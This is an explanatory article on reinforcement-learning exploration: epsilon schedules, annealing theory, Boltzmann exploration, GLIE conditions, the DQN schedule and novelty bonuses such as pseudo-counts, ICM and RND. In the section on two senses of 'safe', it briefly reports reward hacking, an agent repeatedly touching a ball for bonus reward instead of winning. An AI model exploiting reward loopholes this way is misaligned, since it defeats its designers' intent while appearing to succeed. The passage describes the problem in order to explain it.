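# Exploration schedules and entropy regularisation in reinforcement learning: can they be set safely in advance?

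## What exploration settings control, and what setting them in advance means

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right answer. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use these methods for board games, robots and online advertising, and to train language models on mathematics and programming problems.

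An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never discover that something else works better. Every method therefore needs some source of variation, and exploration settings are the numbers and rules that control how much. The question is whether an engineer can choose these settings before training starts and then rely on them.

### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example. In state 65, which offers four actions, the agent takes action 2, gets a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, gets a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It tries action 2 again, but gets a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same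 state had two different results, so a single try is weak evidence. The agent also doesn't learn what rewards the other three actions would have given, whereas in supervised learning the training data contain the correct answer.

The rule that gives the probability of each action in each state is the policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards from now on with later rewards counted for less:

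G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to get there sooner.

When the agent is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward often comes only at the end, when an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer. This setup is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and one complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout.

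### How a learner stays wrong for ever

The simplest problem that shows the need for exploration is the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and a few options with unknown average payoffs. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options. One pays 1 with probability 0.9, the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise they pay nothing. A greedy learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average payoff so far.

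With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good option gives a reward of 0 on its single trial and the bad one gives 1. The good option's average is now 0. The bad option's average will fall towards 0.1, but its one early success keeps it above 0, so the learner never tries the good option again. It loses 0.8 in expected reward on every further round, which is the difference between the two options, called the action gap. Regret is the total reward lost over a run compared with always acting optimally. In an unlucky run of a million rounds, it is about 800,000. Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, it is still at least 8,000, and it doubles when the run doubles in length, so longer training does not solve the problem.

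Some problems don't have this trap. If the learner knows that the two success rates add up to 1, an average near 0.1 on one option implies that the other pays about 0.9, so the learner switches without any deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a general test for problems with a finite list of possible payoff functions. Greedy learning fails if the list contains what they call a decoy, which is a false payoff function that is right about some inferior option's payoff but wrongly ranks that option best. Everything the learner sees while taking that option fits the decoy, so nothing corrects the mistake. They prove that a greedy learner that starts with one trial per option then has a positive chance of staying on the inferior option forever. If the list contains no decoy, regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

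That chance can be very small, as Slivkins and colleagues point out. Jedor and colleagues also found greedy learning hard to beat when many options are nearly as good as the best and the run is short. How much exploration a task needs thus depends on how many good options there are, how far apart they lie and how long the run will be, and an engineer often does not know these things at the start.

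### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For a given state it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For four actions:

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Chance that 100 choices never include a given less-favoured action |
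|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | under one in a trillion (any given action) |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | about 0.94 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | about 0.17 | about 37% |

The middle figure is the sum of 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 for the favoured action and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23 for each of the other three. As the last column shows, an agent at 0.17 nats can go a hundred steps without trying a particular alternative, and an action it doesn't try cannot earn the reward that would make it more likely. This is why people who train agents watch entropy. In language-model training, entropy often drops close to zero early on, a failure known as entropy collapse.

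Entropy doesn't measure whether a policy favours good actions or bad ones. A policy that puts 0.97 on the worst action has the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on the best. Randomness at each step also doesn't guarantee that the agent sees much of its world. Taricco's review of the field, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a policy can be random in every state and still remain in a small region, much as someone who tosses a coin before each step tends to stay near the starting point. The review makes a similar point about language models, which can be uncertain about the next token without trying different ways of solving the problem.

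### Three kinds of setting, and the KL penalty

Schedules of random actions change behaviour directly. In the standard version, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the one that looks best. If there are four actions and the random draw covers all of them, an epsilon of 0.4 gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 from the table, and an epsilon of 0.04 gives the last row. The random draw does not depend on how good the actions look. In an example of Murphy's with two actions and epsilon at 0.1, the weaker action gets 5% of the choices whether the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10 or 1.00 and 9.00. Kaelbling and colleagues objected that a hopeless alternative gets as many trials as a promising one. Engineers commonly start epsilon high and lower it as the estimates improve.

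An exploration bonus instead changes the reward, giving the agent extra for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly. The bonus shrinks as those states become familiar. The engineer chooses how to measure novelty and how much weight to give it relative to the task's own reward. Bonuses are meant for tasks where reward is rare. If the agent must take ten particular actions in a row to get any reward, with four to choose from each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until then, the task's reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

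With an entropy term in the training objective, the agent maximises reward plus α times the policy's entropy, where α is the entropy coefficient. (Some papers call α the temperature, which is easily confused with the sampling temperature used when a language model generates text.) Suppose the best of four actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A policy that always takes the best action scores 1.00 whatever α is, because its entropy is zero. A policy that takes the best action with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1 scores 0.7 + 0.94α, which is lower than 1.00 at α = 0.1 (0.79) but higher at α = 0.5 (1.17).

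Language-model training often includes another term that looks similar, the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

where q(a) is the reference model's probability for the action. An entropy term pulls the policy towards uniform probabilities, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference, whatever that happens to be. Let the reference be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01. A uniform policy has the highest possible entropy, yet it pays a penalty of 2.08 nats. A policy that copies the reference has an entropy of only 0.17 and pays nothing. A policy that puts the 0.97 on a different action has that same low entropy and pays 4.39. The two terms coincide, up to a constant, only when the reference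 is itself uniform. A KL penalty can therefore preserve variety that the reference model already has, but if the reference is narrow it holds the policy to that narrowness.

### Fixed values, preset schedules and feedback rules

The simplest way to set any of these in advance is to pick a value and keep it, such as an epsilon of 0.1 throughout training. A preset schedule lets the value change, but only with elapsed training time. In *Dynamical Audio-Visual Navigation* (2022), which studies agents that track moving sounds, epsilon falls linearly from its starting value to zero over the planned number of rounds. If it starts at 1 and the plan is 10,000 rounds, epsilon is 0.75 after 2,500 rounds and 0.5 after 5,000, whether or not the agent has learned anything. Such a schedule requires knowing the length of the run beforehand, and it suits changing tasks badly because the agent has stopped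 exploring by the time the later changes arrive.

A feedback rule changes the setting during the run in response to measurements. The best-known example adjusts the entropy coefficient to hold entropy near a chosen level, the target entropy. It raises the coefficient when measured entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. Taricco writes that a fixed coefficient can work in simple domains but is often brittle across tasks and reward scales. The four-action example shows this brittleness. If the reward for the best action doubles from 1 to 2 and α stays at 0.5, the ranking of the two policies reverses, with the certain policy now scoring 2.00 and the spread-out one 1.87.

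Engineers write both preset schedules and feedback rules before the run, but the two methods control different quantities. An engineer who presets the entropy coefficient knows its value at every step, but not the resulting entropy, which depends on rewards that the agent has yet to find. A feedback rule specifies a target entropy, the quantity to measure and the speed of adjustment. If the rule works, the entropy is roughly known in advance, while the coefficient changes as needed to keep it near the target. Epsilon is a special case because it acts directly on the action probabilities. An engineer who presets it knows how random the behaviour will be at each step, though not which action will be favoured.

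There are reasonable arguments for and against setting exploration in advance. Jedor and colleagues object to forced exploration, such as a fixed share of random actions, because it performs optimally only when its parameters match the problem, and in practice nobody knows the problem well enough to match them. Methods that adapt to the data avoid some of this difficulty, though they also need careful tuning. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), however, counts it as a strength of epsilon-greedy that it does not depend on learning progress. If it did, poor exploration could damage the policy, which could then make exploration even worse. A preset schedule avoids this feedback loop, but it also cannot adjust when training stalls.

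### Two senses of "safe"

Calling an exploration setting safe can mean that training reliably reaches good performance, so that most runs succeed without collapsing or depending on a lucky random seed. It can also mean that the agent does no damage while it explores and finishes training without any harmful behaviour that exploration helped it find.

In a clinical trial, one of the applications of bandit methods that Murphy lists, the action is the treatment a patient receives. With two treatments and epsilon at 0.1, one patient in twenty gets the treatment that currently looks worse, or about 100 people in a trial of 2,000. This happens even if the learning goes perfectly, because the algorithm learns partly from those patients' results. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while the benefit goes mostly to later ones. In a simulator,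 the same epsilon uses only computing time.

Regret partly connects the two senses. Kaelbling and colleagues preferred it to speed of learning because an algorithm that moves quickly towards the optimum may incur needlessly large penalties on the way, and regret includes mistakes whenever they happen. But regret is measured in units of reward, so damage that the reward function leaves out adds nothing to it, however bad the damage is.

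An agent can also earn high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Such a run looks like a success on a plot of reward against time. More exploration may make reward hacking more likely, because an agent that tries more things has more chances to find the loophole as well as the intended solution.

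Claims that an agent learns reliably and that it avoids harm therefore need separate evidence. An agent confined to a few harmless actions will do no damage but may never learn the task. High final scores across many random seeds support a claim about reliability, but judging harm requires examining the actions taken during training and how the finished policy earns its reward.

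## Schedules that reduce random actions over time

Engineers say they "anneal" epsilon when they lower it during training. Machine learning took the word from simulated annealing, an optimisation method of the 1980s named after the metalworking practice of heating a metal and cooling it slowly. The theory of simulated annealing gives an exact relationship between the task and the right speed of cooling.

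### Simulated annealing and Hajek's theorem

Simulated annealing searches a large but finite set for the arrangement with the lowest score, such as the shortest route through a list of cities. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe the procedure in *Simulated Annealing* (1992). At each step, the algorithm picks a random neighbour of the current arrangement. If the neighbour's score is no higher, the algorithm moves there. If the score is higher by x, it moves with probability exp(−x/T), where T is the temperature. It accepts a move that raises the score by 2 about 14% of the time at T = 1, but only about once in 22,000 tries at T = 0.2. A cooling schedule lowers T towards zero, so the algorithm often accepts worse arrangements at first and rarely does later.

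The search can get stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement with a lower objective value than all its neighbours but not the lowest overall. To get out, it has to accept higher values for a while. The depth of such a minimum is the smallest climb needed to reach the best arrangement, and D is the depth of the deepest one. Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) shows that the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if the temperature T(t) falls to zero and the sum of exp(−D/T(t)) over all steps t is infinite. For the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), each term equals (1 + t) to the power −D/c, so the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least D.

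Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain why. The search repeatedly tries to leave the deepest trap, and each attempt succeeds with probability of about exp(−D/T). If these probabilities sum to infinity, the search never stops escaping. If the sum is finite, escapes eventually stop, and the search may then be permanently stuck in the wrong place. For example, if D = 3 and c = 3, the chance of escape at step t is about 1/t, which sums to infinity over all steps. If c is 1.5 instead, the chance is about 1/t², and the sum stays below 2 however long the search runs.

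An engineer rarely knows D, because measuring it requires knowing where the best arrangement is and what lies on the way there. Choosing a large c to be safe makes cooling very slow. The schedule needs about exp(c/T) steps to cool to a temperature T, so with c = 10 it reaches 1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.5 after about 485 million. A geometric schedule that multiplies the temperature by 0.999 at every step gets from 10 to 0.5 in about 3,000 steps, but it fails Hajek's condition for every positive D.

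According to Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, practitioners consider the convergent algorithms too slow and usually prefer non-convergent ones with faster schedules. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report mixed results for geometric cooling in a large study by Johnson and colleagues. In cutting a network in two, it did at best about 5% better than traditional methods given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it consistently did worse than a well-known specialised algorithm.

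The guarantee has little practical value, so giving it up may do little harm. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call such long-run analyses "largely irrelevant". They compare annealing with a plain random walk that records the best arrangement it has visited, which has the better guarantee for very long runs. The constants in these bounds are often larger than the number of possible arrangements, so the theory cannot show that annealing is better than checking every arrangement. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also knew of no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature over time instead of holding it constant.

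The choice of schedule still affects results. In one comparison that they cite, three cooling schedules gave solutions to the network problem that differed in quality by up to 10%. *Temperature schedules for simulated annealing* (1994) computed the optimal schedule for a simple problem and found that standard schedules generally did well if their first and last temperatures were suitable. The engineer then has to choose only two numbers, but suitable values depend on the size of the cost differences in the problem.

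### Epsilon that falls as 1/t

Bandit theory offers a guarantee that applies to runs of finite length. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, begin with the observation that a constant epsilon makes regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. They let epsilon fall instead:

εₜ = min(1, cK/(d²t))

The learner acts entirely at random for the first cK/d² steps, where c is a constant, K is the number of options, and d is the engineer's cautious estimate of the action gap. After that, epsilon declines in proportion to 1/t.

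The theorem requires all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate d to be above zero and no larger than the true gap between the best option and the next best, and the constant c to be large enough, with a suggested value above 5. The probability of choosing any particular inferior option at step t is then at most c/(d²t), plus terms that shrink faster, so total regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The theorem is stated from step cK/d, but its proof works from cK/d², the step at which epsilon begins to fall. The proof's starting point is later and safer to rely on.

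Suppose there are two options, c is 6, the run lasts 100,000 steps and the true gap is 0.2:

| Assumed gap d | Steps with epsilon at 1 | Random choices in the whole run | Expected reward lost through them | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | about 6,500 | about 650 | yes |
| 0.2 | 300 | about 2,040 | about 204 | yes |
| 0.4 | 75 | about 615 | about 61 | no |

For d = 0.2, the 2,040 random choices consist of 300 fully random steps and about 1,740 more (300 × ln(100,000/300)) spread over the rest of the run. Half of all random choices land on the worse option and lose 0.2 each. An engineer who assumes a gap of 0.1 therefore loses three times as much as necessary.

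Assuming 0.4 looks best in the table, but the guarantee no longer holds. Apart from its random choices, the learner picks the worse option whenever that option has the higher average so far. The proof bounds the probability of this error by a term that shrinks as t to the power −cΔ²/(2d²), where Δ is the true gap. If d equals Δ, the exponent is −3 and these errors soon die out. If d is twice Δ, the exponent is −0.75, and the bound on the total number of errors grows roughly as the fourth root of time, which eventually exceeds any logarithm.

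A run can still succeed without the guarantee. With d = 0.4, each option still gets about 300 random trials, which leaves a standard error of at most 0.04 in the difference between the two averages. A gap of 0.2 is five times that, so nearly every run would rank the options correctly. But if the true gap were 0.02, 300 trials would give very little evidence about which option is better. An engineer who wanted the theorem to cover that case would have to set d to 0.02, which would make about 66,000 of the 100,000 steps random.

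Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven problems with two or ten options, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 plays. They set d to the true gap, which an engineer would not normally know, and still found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all seven. The schedule was almost always the best method when they tuned c separately for each problem, but its performance fell quickly on all but one problem when c was somewhat off. It also did worse when there were many inferior options of differing quality, because random exploration selects them all equally often. In the same paper, they prove logarithmic regret for a method based on confidence bonuses, which does not require knowing the gap.

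### Explore-then-commit and the unknown horizon

A cruder schedule puts all the exploration at the start. In explore-then-commit, the learner tries each option m times and then takes the one with the best average for the rest of the run. With two options and rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of committing to the wrong one is at most exp(−mΔ²). Over a run of n steps, the expected loss is therefore at most about

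mΔ + nΔ exp(−mΔ²),

where the first part is the cost of the trials and the second is the cost of a wrong commitment.

With a gap of 0.2 and 100,000 steps again, the trials lose only 10 in expected reward when m = 50, but the bound on the chance of a wrong commitment is 13.5%. This bound is loose, and the true chance is about 2% if the options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. But a run that commits wrongly loses nearly 20,000, so the average loss from wrong commitments is still about 400. When m = 200, the trials lose 40 and the bound falls to about 1 in 3,000. The formula is smallest when m is ln(nΔ²)/Δ², or about 207 here.

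The best m depends on both the gap and the length of the run, n, called the horizon. For 10 million steps, the best m rises to about 322. A learner that stays at 200 keeps the same small chance of a permanent mistake, but that mistake loses more reward with every step. A run of 300 steps is too short for 200 trials of each option. Unlike explore-then-commit and linear schedules that end at zero, the 1/t schedule avoids this problem because it never stops exploring altogether.

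Often nobody knows how long a learner will be in use. The standard remedy is the doubling trick, which divides the run into blocks of 1,000 steps, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. At the start of each block, the learner discards what it has learned and begins again with settings suited to that block's length. After 100,000 steps it is in the seventh block. With a gap of 0.2, it has tried the worse option about 1,010 times during its exploration phases, compared with 207 for a learner set up from the start for 100,000 steps.

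The penalty is therefore about a factor of five in this example, and the method still requires knowing the gap. Starting afresh is tolerable when the learner stores only two averages, but much less attractive for a neural network that took weeks to train.

### Boltzmann exploration

Unlike epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann exploration (also called softmax exploration) takes account of how good each action looks. The probability of an action depends on its estimated value:

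p(a) ∝ exp(estimated value of a / T)

The temperature T divides the estimated action values, much as a language model's sampling temperature divides the scores of possible tokens. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the method's early use to Watkins in 1989 and Lin in 1992. If two actions have estimated values of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent picks the weaker one 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and about once in 22,000 choices at 0.02. At very high temperatures, the choices approach uniform.

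The usual schedule lowers T as training proceeds. Kaelbling and colleagues warned in 1996 that the method struggles when actions have similar values, and that it may converge more slowly than necessary unless the temperature schedule is tuned very carefully. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed that poor tuning is not the only problem, because a single temperature for all actions has to serve two conflicting purposes.

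One purpose of a schedule is to stop wasting trials once the estimates are good. Suppose the learner knows both average payoffs exactly, the gap Δ between them is 0.2, and the temperature falls as 1/ln t. The probability of choosing the worse option at step t is then 1/(1 + t^0.2). This is still 9% after 100,000 steps, and it takes more than nine billion steps to reach 1%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, to keep regret on the order of (log t)/Δ, the temperature must fall at least about as fast as Δ/log t, which in this example is one fifth of the temperature at each step.

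A schedule must also let the learner recover from bad luck. In their counterexample, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the better one gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and otherwise 0. Suppose Δ is 0.2, the temperature is 1/(4 ln t), and the learner starts by trying each option once. With probability 0.3, the better option gives 0, so its estimated value is 0. The chance of trying it again at step t is then 1/(1 + t²). These chances add up to a finite number, as they do in an annealing search that cools too quickly. From the third step onwards, the learner has a 68% chance of never trying the better option again. About one run in five (0.3 × 0.68) therefore loses an average of 0.2 per step forever. Their theorem covers every schedule whose temperature is below 1/(2 log t) from the start.

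When the gap is smaller than 0.5, therefore, no schedule that cools at a steady logarithmic rate works well. Lowering the temperature fast enough to stop the learner wasting steps on worse actions can also prevent it from ever recovering from unlucky early rewards.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues summarise this as the failure of any monotone schedule, meaning one whose temperature only moves in one direction, but their theorems prove somewhat less. They give a schedule that achieves logarithmic regret and whose temperature never rises, although they call it non-monotone. It holds the temperature at 1 for the first 16eK(log T)/Δ² steps, where T here is the length of the run, and then lowers it to Δ/log(tΔ²).

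This schedule is close to explore-then-commit, and setting it requires knowing both the gap between the options' average rewards and the horizon, or total number of steps. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and a horizon of 100,000 steps, the learner chooses almost evenly between the options for about the first 25,000 steps. With a gap of 0.1, this first phase would take slightly longer than the entire run. A single temperature can therefore work, but engineers rarely know enough to set it.

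Their remedy gives each option its own temperature. Choosing by Boltzmann probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each estimate and picking the option with the highest result. In their variant, the size of the noise for an option is C/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that option and C is a constant. An option with 4 trials gets noise of size C/2, and one with 400 trials gets C/20. An option that did badly on its only trial keeps its large noise, so the learner will try it again.

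The variant needs neither the gap nor the horizon. Its regret grows with the square of the logarithm of time, which is slightly worse than the best methods achieve. It does need a value for C that fits how noisy the rewards are, and underestimating the noise can severely hurt performance. It is a feedback rule in the sense used here, because the amount of exploration depends on counts the learner collects during the run.

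*MaxInfoRL* (2024) cites the 2017 result and describes both epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration as undirected, because neither seeks out actions whose value is uncertain. Max-Boltzmann, a 1999 hybrid of the two, is also undirected. It takes the greedy action most of the time and draws from the Boltzmann probabilities with probability epsilon, so the engineer has to tune both epsilon and the Boltzmann temperature.

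It can also be useful to stop cooling early. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies learners that see a description of each case, such as a patient or a user, and predict rewards with a linear formula that may be wrong. For two common ways of estimating that formula, the Boltzmann probabilities settle if the temperature is high enough, even when the formula is wrong. At a low temperature, small changes in the estimates cause large jumps in the probabilities, and the argument no longer applies. Settled probabilities aren't necessarily good ones, but they make it easier to draw statistical conclusions from the data.

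### Problems with many states

In a bandit problem, the learner can try any option at any time. In a sequential problem, it first has to reach the state in which an action is available, and its own choices determine which states it reaches. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set out two conditions for exploration in this setting:

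1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it tries every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the policy becomes greedy: it always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

A policy is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and, in the limit, chooses only the actions with the highest estimated value. The learning algorithm SARSA converges to an optimal policy if it follows a GLIE policy and some further assumptions hold. The problem must be finite, with every state reachable from every other. The algorithm must store a separate table entry for the value of each action in each state, and its learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate.

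One of their schedules sets epsilon in state s to c/n(s), where c is between 0 and 1 and n(s) is the number of visits to that state so far. Counting visits instead of time steps matters when some states are hard to reach. Suppose epsilon fell as 1/t, where t is the time step, and the agent could enter a certain state only through a random action. Taking a random action in that state at step t would then require two unlikely events, one to enter and one to experiment, with a joint probability of roughly 1/t². The agent would keep returning to the state forever but would experiment there only a finite number of times. With a separate count for each state, epsilon in a state falls only as the agent visits that state. The engineer therefore fixes the formula in advance, but the values of epsilon depend on which states the agent visits during the run.

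GLIE excludes some bad schedules, but satisfying it guarantees nothing about a finite run. If c is 0.5 and the agent visits a state a million times, the expected number of random actions there is 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000), or about 7. With four actions, that is fewer than two random trials each. The schedule still satisfies GLIE because the sum grows without limit as visits increase. In the bandit example with a gap of 0.2, the schedule of Auer and colleagues also falls as 1/t, but with 300 in the numerator instead of 0.5. Both schedules satisfy the limit conditions, and only the constant determines whether the learner finds the better option in a reasonable time.

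The conditions also don't restrict how training begins. A schedule that switches to c/n(s) after a trillion steps is GLIE whether those steps were all random or all greedy. Singh and colleagues also give a GLIE version of Boltzmann exploration, whose temperature depends on the number of visits to the state and on the spread of the estimated values. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that when this version is applied to bandits, its regret grows more slowly than time, but only barely so in some problems.

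GLIE is also not necessary for success in practice. Singh and colleagues mention programs that learned well with purely greedy choices, including the best backgammon program of the time and a lift controller.

Permanent exploration would let the agent keep adapting to a changing task, which a falling epsilon does not. However, Singh and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour would then never become fully optimal. Their convergence proof for permanent exploration also requires the learning steps to shrink towards zero, so, as they remark, the agent ends up still exploring but unable to learn from what it finds.

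The amount of exploration can change which action is best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, in which one action leads towards a place where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. For an agent that makes no exploratory moves, that action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If half the actions are exploratory, the agent sometimes makes that wrong move by accident, and the alternative becomes better, worth 58.8 against 58.6.

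SARSA learns the value of what the agent does, including its random moves, so it tends to keep the agent away from places where exploring is dangerous. Q-learning estimates values as if the agent would act greedily from the next step on, so its estimates leave out this risk. With SARSA, lowering epsilon can therefore send the agent down a riskier route late in training, which is correct behaviour if the random moves have stopped.

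### The DQN schedule

The most widely copied epsilon schedule comes from DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system, which used one neural network design to learn dozens of Atari video games from the screen image. *Paper 35* (2020), a set of notes on the DQN publication, reproduces the method. Epsilon fell in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed at 0.1 for the rest of the 50 million training frames. The developers chose this and their other settings by an informal search on five games, then applied them to all 49.

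DQN is a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of values with a neural network, so the convergence theorems for tables don't apply to it. Its epsilon also never reaches zero, so the policy that collects the data never becomes greedy. Epsilon declines during only the first 2% of training, when it averages 0.55 and produces about 550,000 random choices. It then stays at 0.1, which produces another 4.9 million, or about nine tenths of the total. Changing that final value therefore changes most of the exploration, even if the slope stays the same.

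Even the unit used to set a schedule's length needs care. DQN chose a new action only on every fourth frame of the game and repeated it in between. The DQN paper equates 50 million frames with about 38 days of play. At the console's 60 frames per second, 50 million screen frames would last less than 10 days, so each counted frame must represent four screen frames. The decline in random actions over the first million counted frames therefore takes about 18 hours of play. If an engineer sets the schedule to one million screen frames instead, the decline ends in less than five hours.

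In a million steps, an agent gets 10,000 attempts at a task that takes 100 steps per attempt, but only 100 attempts at one that takes 10,000. A language model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer would also complete only 100 answers, if each token counts as one action. The number of available actions also matters, and so does how fast the network learns, since lowering epsilon makes sense only once the estimates are somewhat reliable. At DQN's learning speed, a million frames was long enough to learn something useful on many Atari games. On another task, a schedule of the same length can end exploration before the agent has seen its first reward, or keep it acting at random long after it has learned what to do.

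## Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states

Epsilon-greedy ignores how often the agent has tried each action, whereas an exploration bonus steers the agent towards the actions it has tried least. In bandit problems, the bonus makes it unnecessary to know the action gap beforehand.

### The upper-confidence rule

In the 2002 paper that introduced their falling-epsilon schedule, Auer and colleagues also analysed a rule that makes no random choices. At step t, the learner computes an index for each option,

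average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option. It then takes the option with the highest index. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any given n, the chance that an option's true average lies above its index is at most 1/t⁴. The index is therefore an optimistic estimate that the data do not yet rule out. An option can have a high index because it pays well or because the learner has rarely tried it, and each further trial shrinks the bonus.

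Suppose there are two options, the run lasts 100,000 steps, and the average rewards settle close to their true values. Because the learner always takes the higher index, the two indices stay roughly level. It therefore tries the worse option until the difference between the two bonuses is about as large as the gap:

| True gap | Trials of the worse option | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 130 | about 53 |
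| 0.2 | about 500 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 1,730 | about 173 |
| 0.02 | about 17,000 | about 340 |

The upper-confidence rule uses the same formula in every row and does not require the gap as an input. It requires only the range of the rewards. If payoffs run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the bonus must be a hundred times larger. A falling-epsilon schedule, by contrast, has to be set for a particular gap, and one that is safe for a gap of 0.02 makes about 66,000 random choices even if the gap is actually 0.4.

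### Count bonuses in sequential problems

When actions lead from one state to another, the agent also needs an incentive to visit unfamiliar states. Model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB; Strehl and Littman, 2008) records how many times, n, the agent has taken each action in each state, along with the average reward and the states that followed. The agent adds β/√n to each average reward, where β is a constant, and plans as if this bonus were part of the real reward. A bonus ten steps away then raises the value of the first step towards it, so the agent can carry out a long sequence of actions that random choices would almost never produce.

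With β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 after one visit, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 10,000. The engineer still has to choose β, and its size relative to the task's rewards matters a great deal. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.05, another gives none, and the agent looks only one step ahead. It chooses the unrewarded action until β/√n falls below 0.05, which takes 4 trials if β is 0.1, 400 if β is 1, and 40,000 if β is 10. The number of wasted trials grows with the square of β, and dividing all the task's rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. In a task with rare rewards, the engineer may have to choose β before learning from any run how large those rewards are.

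*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes optimism-based methods, which build the bonus into the initial value estimates instead of adding a separate term. If every estimate starts too high, trying an action tends to lower its estimate, so untried actions look better by comparison. The engineer has to decide how high to set the initial estimates.

### Substitutes for counts in large state spaces

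A video-game screen rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every visit count would stay at 1 and the bonus would never shrink. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of substitute for exact visit counts.

Pseudo-counts come from a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

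N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ),

and the bonus is β/√N. If one more viewing raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.0149, the pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus about 0.71β. If it rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus 0.10β. Screens that resemble familiar ones thus get a high count even if the agent has never seen them exactly.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) instead gives the agent a bonus for prediction errors. One network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network, the inverse model, uses the features before and after a step to predict which action the agent took. Training these two networks together favours features that the agent's actions influence. A third network, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error is the bonus.

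Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). RND uses two neural networks. The first, called the target network, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent visits. Its error is small on screens like those it has trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

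### Noise, fading and distraction

Prediction error measures novelty only if experience makes the outcome predictable. Suppose a button shows one of two pictures at random, which the features encode as 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent presses the button. ICM's inverse model filters out changes that have nothing to do with the agent, but it may keep this one, because a new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button.

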